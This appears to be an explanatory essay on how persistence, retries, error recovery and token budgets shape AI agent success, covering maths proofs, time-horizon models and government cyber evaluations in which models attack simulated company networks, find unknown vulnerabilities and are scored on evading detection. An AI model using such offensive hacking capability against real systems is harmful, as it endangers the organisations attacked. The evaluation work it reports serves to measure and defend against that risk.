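Of the 200 solutions, 137 were wrong even though the AI verifier had accepted them. Another 50 were valid but useless because they solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant. Sometimes the problem statement contained an error, but more often Aletheia had misread an ambiguous term. Eight of the remaining 13 solutions were already in the literature, one of them as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

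Thirteen out of 700 may understate the success rate, because the mathematicians graded only the solutions that the AI verifier accepted, and it may have discarded correct proofs. To find the 13 useful solutions, people had to deal with 187 others that were wrong or beside the point.

Finding out whether a solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question took Feng and colleagues the most time, even more than checking the proofs. This search reduced their count of new solutions from nine to five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts it at four. Feng and colleagues say that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

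### Mathematics since then

AI has since solved far harder problems, and Lean now does much of the checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that on August 1, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and wrote out the results fully in Lean.

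In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, sooner than human referees could have read it.

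Lean can't check whether a formal statement captures the problem people care about. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures that an AI system translated into Lean, acknowledges that some translations are probably wrong and that those are probably easier to settle. A persistent agent would therefore tend to settle the flawed statements first. In an earlier project, an agent settled nine of 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four of them.

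The famous proofs are also weak evidence of how much persistence contributed. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, and AI companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how many problems they failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to provide this missing information. Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult conjectures from his website. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and a proof counted only if Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

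Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. Difficulty varied as much as it had on the older benchmarks. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two others in one of three each. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 more conjectures.

Including the extra attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing power, or about $44,000 per conjecture, compared with roughly $10,000 in the original benchmark run. Repeated attempts found more solutions, but each new one cost much more than the first two, even with a verifier that can check proofs indefinitely and almost never accepts a wrong one.

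## Predicting long tasks from per-step accuracy

Repeated sampling starts the whole task again after a failure. An agent can often do something cheaper and repeat only the step that went wrong. The value of this is easiest to see from a task that doesn't allow it. Suppose the task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins everything. Then

success = p^n

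An agent with 90% per-step accuracy completes 32 such steps with probability 0.9^32, or about 3%.

Now suppose the agent notices when a step fails and can try each step up to three times. By the pass@k formula, its chance of getting a given step right rises from 90% to 99.9%. Over n steps,

success = (1 − (1 − p)^3)^n

For the same agent and the same 32 steps, this is about 97%. With retries, a successful run takes only about 35 tries on average instead of 32. But an evaluator who stopped the agent after 32 tries would measure 3% again, because the agent would have to get every step right the first time. Roig's benchmark had a cap of this kind, set at 20 rounds. On one task that involved creating many folders and files, an agent could run out of rounds before finishing if too many of its calls failed.

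The second formula assumes that the agent detects every failed step, can undo it, and has the same chance of success on each new try. If it notices only half of its mistakes, it gets all 32 steps right about 18% of the time. Allowing more than three tries hardly helps, because the agent never retries a step it wrongly believes it got right. If it can't undo its mistakes, or makes the same mistake on every try, its success rate falls back to 3%.

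### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks succeeds at 64% of two-hour tasks.

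The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. If r is the failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−rt). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of −ln(0.8) ÷ r, and setting it equal to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of −ln(0.5) ÷ r. The failure rate cancels out of the ratio:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent, good or bad.

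A constant failure rate predicts that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, and METR's early results came fairly close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about four times shorter. Ord considered this within the margin of error. Ord's exponential curves also followed the success rates of six models about as well as METR's own curves did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though this comparison relied on plots, not a statistical test. But the 80% horizons were consistently shorter than predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

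The fit looks worse for a newer model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Part of the gap may come from METR's curve, which is sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two, so the ratio was again roughly a quarter. The 80% horizon also depends on how it is defined. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts it at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length and 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

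Human results depart from the model even more clearly. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. The model would then predict a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but people managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data may mix people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that let the rate change during a task:

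success = exp(−(rt)^k)

If k is 1, the new model is the same as the old one. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, so METR's early ratios lie between that figure and the old model's ratio.

The choice of curve matters a lot for work that requires high reliability. Ord notes that the new curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts. METR found that both types of curve predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well, so there isn't much reason to trust either figure.

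### Easy tasks, hard tasks and longer tasks

A falling failure rate might mean that persistent agents solve their problems as they go, but it can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with 90% probability and each hour of a hard task with 10% probability, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. The agent succeeds at 50% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, it would succeed at 25% of the two-hour tasks, but it succeeds at 41%, nearly all of them easy. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

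Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that neither type of curve can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. METR's repeated runs of the same tasks contain more information, and Zhao found no evidence in them that the rate falls. For some of the strongest models, the runs suggested that it rises. This reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task.

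Zhao tested that kind of assumption on a simple arithmetic task. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot with 100 problems and eight runs of each, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Under the p^n rule, the two numbers should have been about the same.

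A follow-up traced most of the drop to the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop at greater lengths. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

These exercises show that measuring p on short tasks and raising it to the power of n may overestimate the chance of completing n steps. They involved only arithmetic without tools, so they can't measure how much harder the early steps of a long agent task become.

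### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a more troubling reason for accuracy to fall. They began by turning the p^n rule around to ask how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model with 99% per-step accuracy has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a benchmark of single questions, lets the model complete tasks ten times longer at the same odds. Sinha and colleagues took the assumptions behind this formula from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who evidently drew a more pessimistic conclusion from them, since one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

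The experiment removed the need for planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

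To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so length alone did some harm. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

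This is the best evidence that sloppiness can compound, because only the errors in the history changed. It applies much less to models that reason at length before answering. With this "thinking" on, Qwen3 models did equally well at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. Zhao's models also reasoned, so thinking evidently doesn't remove the problem of longer tasks. When Sinha and colleagues gave thinking models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the p^n rule, these correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%.

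The running total is also an unforgiving task. The model gets no sign that its total is wrong, and Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed even if the model later corrected its error. They acknowledge that correction could help a great deal where mistakes are easy to undo. For evidence from more realistic tasks, they read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and roughly classified the failures by hand. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, resembled the same pattern, as did 33% on a simulated shop and 48% on simulated household tasks. Some of the agents were just repeating an action that hadn't worked.

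Asking the models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checking used up their context and introduced new mistakes. Showing them only the last few turns worked better, which was possible because they needed only the latest total to continue.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this remedy to its extreme. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

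Each call to the model made a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The system asked for several answers and accepted one when it was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Without voting, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a two-vote lead for each move raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a three-vote lead, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

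In theory, a much sloppier model could do the same. The formula implies that an agent with 90% accuracy needs a lead of eight votes, or about ten answers per move, for a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. This again assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, two runs over 10,000 moves never went wrong on the same move. In the full run, however, a few moves were strangely difficult, and one took 18 rounds. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because the model had often become confused before giving them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong.

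The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The position fits in a short prompt, so an agent doesn't need to know what happened earlier. Each move has one correct answer under the given strategy, so the system can count votes by exact match. The steps are also nearly uniform, and a model that is good at one is usually good at the next. When Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their running totals, it helped only slightly, perhaps because every vote was based on the same flawed history.

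Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether language models could execute a very long plan, and showed that this is possible. But they supplied the plan and divided it into steps. In open-ended work, an agent has to do both itself, and votes may be split among several sensible plans. If a mistaken plan won the vote, the agent could execute every later step perfectly and still not solve the problem. Meyerson and colleagues also reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the agents chose how to split up the task, but that task is much simpler than running a research project.

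### How often agents recover

Most agents don't vote on every step, so their success depends on how well they deal with their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help, typically in two or three steps.

Recovery rates varied a good deal between models. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% and made only about half as many errors per run. This fits Roig's observation that the best model guessed less and recovered more. These studies didn't find a sloppy agent that was exceptionally good at recovering, though one is possible. In *ReflectPO* (2026), which used different tasks and another language model as the judge,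 the much smaller Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps.

These rates are far below what the opening example requires. If every unrecovered error is fatal, an agent with 90% per-step accuracy must recover from 99% of its errors to finish a 32-step task 97% of the time. An agent that recovered from 65.9% would finish only about a third of the time.

Many errors aren't fatal, however. In successful runs that contained errors, agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of them, leaving more than a quarter unfixed. In failed runs, they recovered from 37.8%. This difference doesn't prove that recovery caused success, since easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix. But counting every wrong step as a failure would clearly have been much too harsh.

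Agents are seriously weak at detecting their own errors. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that try to correct their reasoning without an external check don't reliably improve it and can make it worse. Tools provide some checks, but often not the right ones. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which agents look up values and enter them in a plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed was entered, without checking that it was correct.

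Pakhomov and colleagues then stopped agents after such a mistake and had other models take over. With an empty note, the new models got 51% of the next few values right. A truthful note about the error raised this to 66%. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The two changes differed in wording and placement as well as truth, so truth may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result limits when Sinha and colleagues' remedy of hiding mistakes works. It helps if the mistake exists only in the conversation, but not if the wrong value is still in the plan.

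Retries aren't fully independent either. Research cited in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that a model is more likely to fail again if its failed attempt is still in its context. Deleting the attempt removes this influence, but also the information about what went wrong. Reversibility is easier to improve. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that raised success rates on long tasks for several models by letting agents return to an earlier state.

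Per-step accuracy is therefore a good predictor for work like the running total, where nothing reveals a mistake and every later result depends on it. It is a poor predictor for an agent fixing code in a sandbox with good tests, because a failed test reveals the error and the agent can restore the old file. Many tasks mix the two kinds of step, and an average over all steps hides the ones that matter most. If one of the 32 steps in the opening example is irreversible, such as sending a payment, the agent's chance of success drops from 97% to 87%. With five such steps it drops to 57%, although per-step accuracy is still 90%.

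## Short cyber tasks run with larger token budgets

An agent can recover from its mistakes only if it has enough of its token budget left. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, published an experiment on how much this matters. Each ran models on some of its private cybersecurity tasks with far larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. Some of the models came out before November 2025 and others during that month.

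AISI's tasks are small and self-contained. The agent must exploit a weakness in a target system to obtain a hidden string of text, which proves that it succeeded. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the company keeps the design of its tasks private so that models are less likely to have memorized the solutions. Such tasks suit a persistent agent, because a failed try uses up only tokens and the hidden string is a very reliable check on success.

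AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. An agent uses up tokens quickly because it rereads the record of its work so far at every step. If that record is 100,000 tokens long, 50 million tokens last about 500 steps, while AISI's older limit of 2.5 million would last 25. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used a tool that condensed the earlier history so the agent could continue. Irregular did something similar.

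According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. The average run at the larger budget cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to about $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few.

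The 8% is probably only a handful of tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed AISI's results on 71 such tasks, with five runs of each. If the March study used a similar number, 8% is about six tasks. Luck also matters with five runs per task, because a model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five. AISI acknowledges that it had enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

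A late success also doesn't prove that the agent was sloppy. It may have spent the tokens correcting mistakes, or the task may have required a lot of work. AISI later looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 cyber and software tasks, and found that these runs needed more tokens when the task took people longer. Evaluations with small budgets therefore underrate careful agents on long tasks too.

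### Why newer models gained more

Until late 2025, evaluators had a reason to keep token budgets small. Many models stopped making progress early, so extra tokens rarely changed the result. AISI attributes this to the models' trouble keeping track of their work, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. An agent with these weaknesses uses most of a larger budget pursuing a wrong approach. Consistent with this explanation, Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from more of its errors than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

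McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, and found that all of them, even the oldest, were still gaining at 50 million tokens. But they set a low threshold, counting a model as still gaining if a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point, which is 0.3 points per doubling. Newer models almost always gained more from extra tokens than older ones.

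McFadyen and colleagues also examined where the improvement between generations came from. Their fitted results imply that, on a task of average difficulty, the newest model was 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to succeed in at least two of its five runs. On tasks that a model could solve at all, the newest model's success rate was 22 points higher, and it wrote about a quarter as many tokens to solve them.

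The models that gained most from a large token budget were also the ones that used a small budget best. This fits poorly with the idea that a clumsy agent can succeed by never giving up, because benefiting from persistence seems to require skill, at least on these tasks.

It's harder to tell how much of that skill comes from the model and how much from the harness. All the models had the same type of harness, so the harness alone can't explain why newer models gained more. But an older model might have continued to improve with a better way of keeping notes. AISI couldn't separate the two contributions precisely.

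### The price of further gains

AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling:

success ≈ 5% + 5.4% × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 points after that another 100 million. To reach 60%, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens. At the March study's prices, an average attempt with that limit would cost at most about $480, compared with $10 for the first 30%. Someone who badly wants the result might still find that cheap. The line must flatten at some point, since success can't exceed 100%.

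*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al.) explains the steady rise task by task. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so its chance of success on that task stays low until the budget approaches the usual amount, then climbs quickly. Different tasks need very different amounts, so each doubling of the budget makes a few more feasible.

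This makes one long attempt different from many short ones. If an agent usually needs 30 million tokens for a task, five attempts with 10 million each will probably all fail, but a single attempt with 50 million has a good chance of succeeding. But in the repeated sampling experiments, every attempt had the same chance of succeeding. An evaluator who allows many short attempts may therefore miss what the agent could do in a long one.

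### Time horizons at two budgets

A small token budget shortens the time horizon, since the horizon depends on success rates. AISI estimated 80% horizons on its short cyber tasks with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect on 50% horizons.

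| Estimate | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, best models, 80% horizon | about 2 hours (2.5M tokens) | about 14 hours (50M tokens) |
| AISI, one recent model, 80% horizon | about 40 minutes (2.5M tokens) | about 4 hours (50M tokens) |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% horizon | 3.1 hours (2M tokens) | 10.5 hours (10M tokens) |

In all three rows, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by 50% to 70%. The best models can often do more than a full day's work, but someone who read only the smaller figure for them would think that they struggle with a morning's work.

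I trust the 14-hour figure less than the 2-hour one. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon appears to be longer than any task AISI tested. AISI also wrote then that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate comes from a penalized fit, a statistical method that gives a finite answer even when a model almost never fails, but that answer depends partly on the penalty the analyst chooses.

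The comparison may also slightly understate how well agents perform with the small budget. AISI appears to have used long runs for both estimates, counting only successes within the first 2.5 million tokens for the small-budget estimate. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might work differently. METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget for this reason, but notes that nobody knows how large the effect is.

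Something besides the token budget evidently limited the best models too. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise in proportion to the time a person needs, or somewhat more slowly. If the budget were the only limit, 20 times as many tokens should have made the models' horizon at least 20 times longer, but it became only seven times longer. The shortfall presumably reflects things that the models couldn't do reliably with any budget in that range.

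The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. At the midpoints of these ranges, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in six months with the larger budget and fivefold with the smaller one.

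Even with the smaller budget, the trend had become much steeper. In February 2026, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, also at 2.5 million tokens. So the choice of models and period changed the estimate about as much as the choice of budget did.

### Does AISI have a good reason for the low cap?

AISI kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens in the series that tracks progress over time, although it said the cap understates what models can do. It wanted results it could compare across models, and success rates low enough to calculate a horizon.

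Comparing models requires a constant token cap, but the cap doesn't have to be low. One practical argument for a low cap is that AISI had already tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus with at most 2.5 million tokens. It would have had to rerun many of them to get comparable results at 50 million. Cost is a weaker argument. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. At $10 per run, that is about $5,400 per model.

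A low token cap may be enough to rank models. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations with just 20 runs cut off at a million tokens. But they also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, and those tasks matter most to someone deciding whether a model has become dangerous. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, a series of evaluations understates how fast models are improving even if the cap stays constant.

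Success rates are high because too few of the tasks are hard for a good model. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Limiting tokens makes the same tasks harder, so models' scores still differ, which METR lists as one reason for fixing a budget. By May 2026, limiting tokens had nearly stopped working. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

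These results also show that the time a task takes a human is only loosely related to the number of tokens an agent uses on it. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task, yet Mythos Preview reliably finished tasks of eight hours or more with 2.5 million.

Harder tasks would be a better solution than a tighter budget, and AISI has since moved on to simulated company networks, including the one in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The low cap was a reasonable way to compare new models with old ones, but it can still underestimate what models can do, and AISI never claimed otherwise. The risk is that people will quote the time horizon without the token budget. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* objects to fixed limits for a related reason, which is that the results depend on an arbitrary cutoff as well as the model's ability,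 and it proposes also reporting the cost per success.

AISI now tests the strongest models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete new tasks. All of this evidence comes from tasks where an agent can easily check whether it has succeeded. AISI cautions that METR's results suggest smaller gains on some software tasks.

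### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Scores have risen quickly since the models in the March study. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that in December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a later model completed some of them. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three sets of tasks.

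| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

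FrontierCyber uses real software and devices, such as databases and phones, without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in them. The benchmark's difficulty labels are less reliable than its total scores. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model tries it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both were tested on the same version of the benchmark.

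GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench but succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, so its average understates what it could achieve with retries.

The assessment doesn't give the token budgets or show how success changed with them, although AISI had called for evaluators to publish their limits in its account of the joint study. Irregular does report that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have been much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token, so Astra needed fewer tokens to succeed. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from challenges where Sol ran out of tokens before it could finish. Plotting each model's success rate against its token budget would show how much of the gap a larger budget could close.

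Evasion, where an agent has to avoid detection, has hardly improved. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 49% in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached only 52%. This may be because persistence helps less when any clumsy attempt can give the agent away.

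## Simulated company networks: results from cyber ranges

Short cyber tasks test one or two skills at a time. An attack on a company involves dozens of such tasks across many machines, and an agent that can do each one separately may still fail to link them. Evaluators test whether an agent can do so with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that it can attack without harming anyone.

### The Last Ones

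AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. McFadyen and colleagues describe the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a route through it.

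A step here is a stage of the attack, which may take many actions. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, enough for about 1,000 actions if the agent processes a 100,000-token record each time. That is roughly 30 actions per step, so an agent could get most of its commands wrong and still finish.

Nobody defended the network, and it lacked the defensive software that many companies have. The agent also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts.

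### Average progress, completions and budget

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps, and never finished.

Mythos Preview completed somewhat more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but it took over the whole network in three of its ten runs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The average also makes Mythos Preview's typical run look better than it was, because the three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average.

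The average also doesn't show where agents get stuck. Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs. If every step had been equally likely to stop it, it would have completed only about 12 steps in a typical failed run. Its failed runs got further than that, which suggests that a few hard steps late in the attack stopped it, though seven runs are too few to be sure. An agent that always got stuck at such a step would have a fairly high average without ever reaching the database.

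A completion rate of three in ten can also understate the threat, because an attacker who can make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

Both scores also depend on the token budget. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack…* reports that on The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while the newest ones improved steeply beyond a million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, and AISI expects it to do better with more.

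The averages are less comparable at large budgets. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens, so nobody knows whether they would have progressed further with more. For several other models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, the average covers 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that.

### A later Mythos Preview and a second range

AISI's other range at the time was Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so the failure is poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

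In May, AISI reported results for a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

The rise from three completions to six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, and AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. A larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the rise, because AISI limited its ranges to 100 million tokens in both reports.

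American and British government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and TechInformed reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That result is much weaker, but it may matter just as much in practice because Moonshot later released the model's weights, which lets other people run it on their own hardware and retry as often as they can afford. It is unclear how many attempts they would need, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of less than 1% or more than 40%.

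### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The range simulates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

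AISI tested three OpenAI models on this cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

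An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what to expect from one attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to the popular comparison between the model's five hours and the five months people spent on the range. Those people were building the network, and nobody has published how long human attackers would need to break into it.

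Even these near-perfect scores depended on long runs. If AISI had stopped every run after 12 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at most six of its 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most five of 11. An evaluator who set that limit might have described both models as unreliable.

### The conditions of the test

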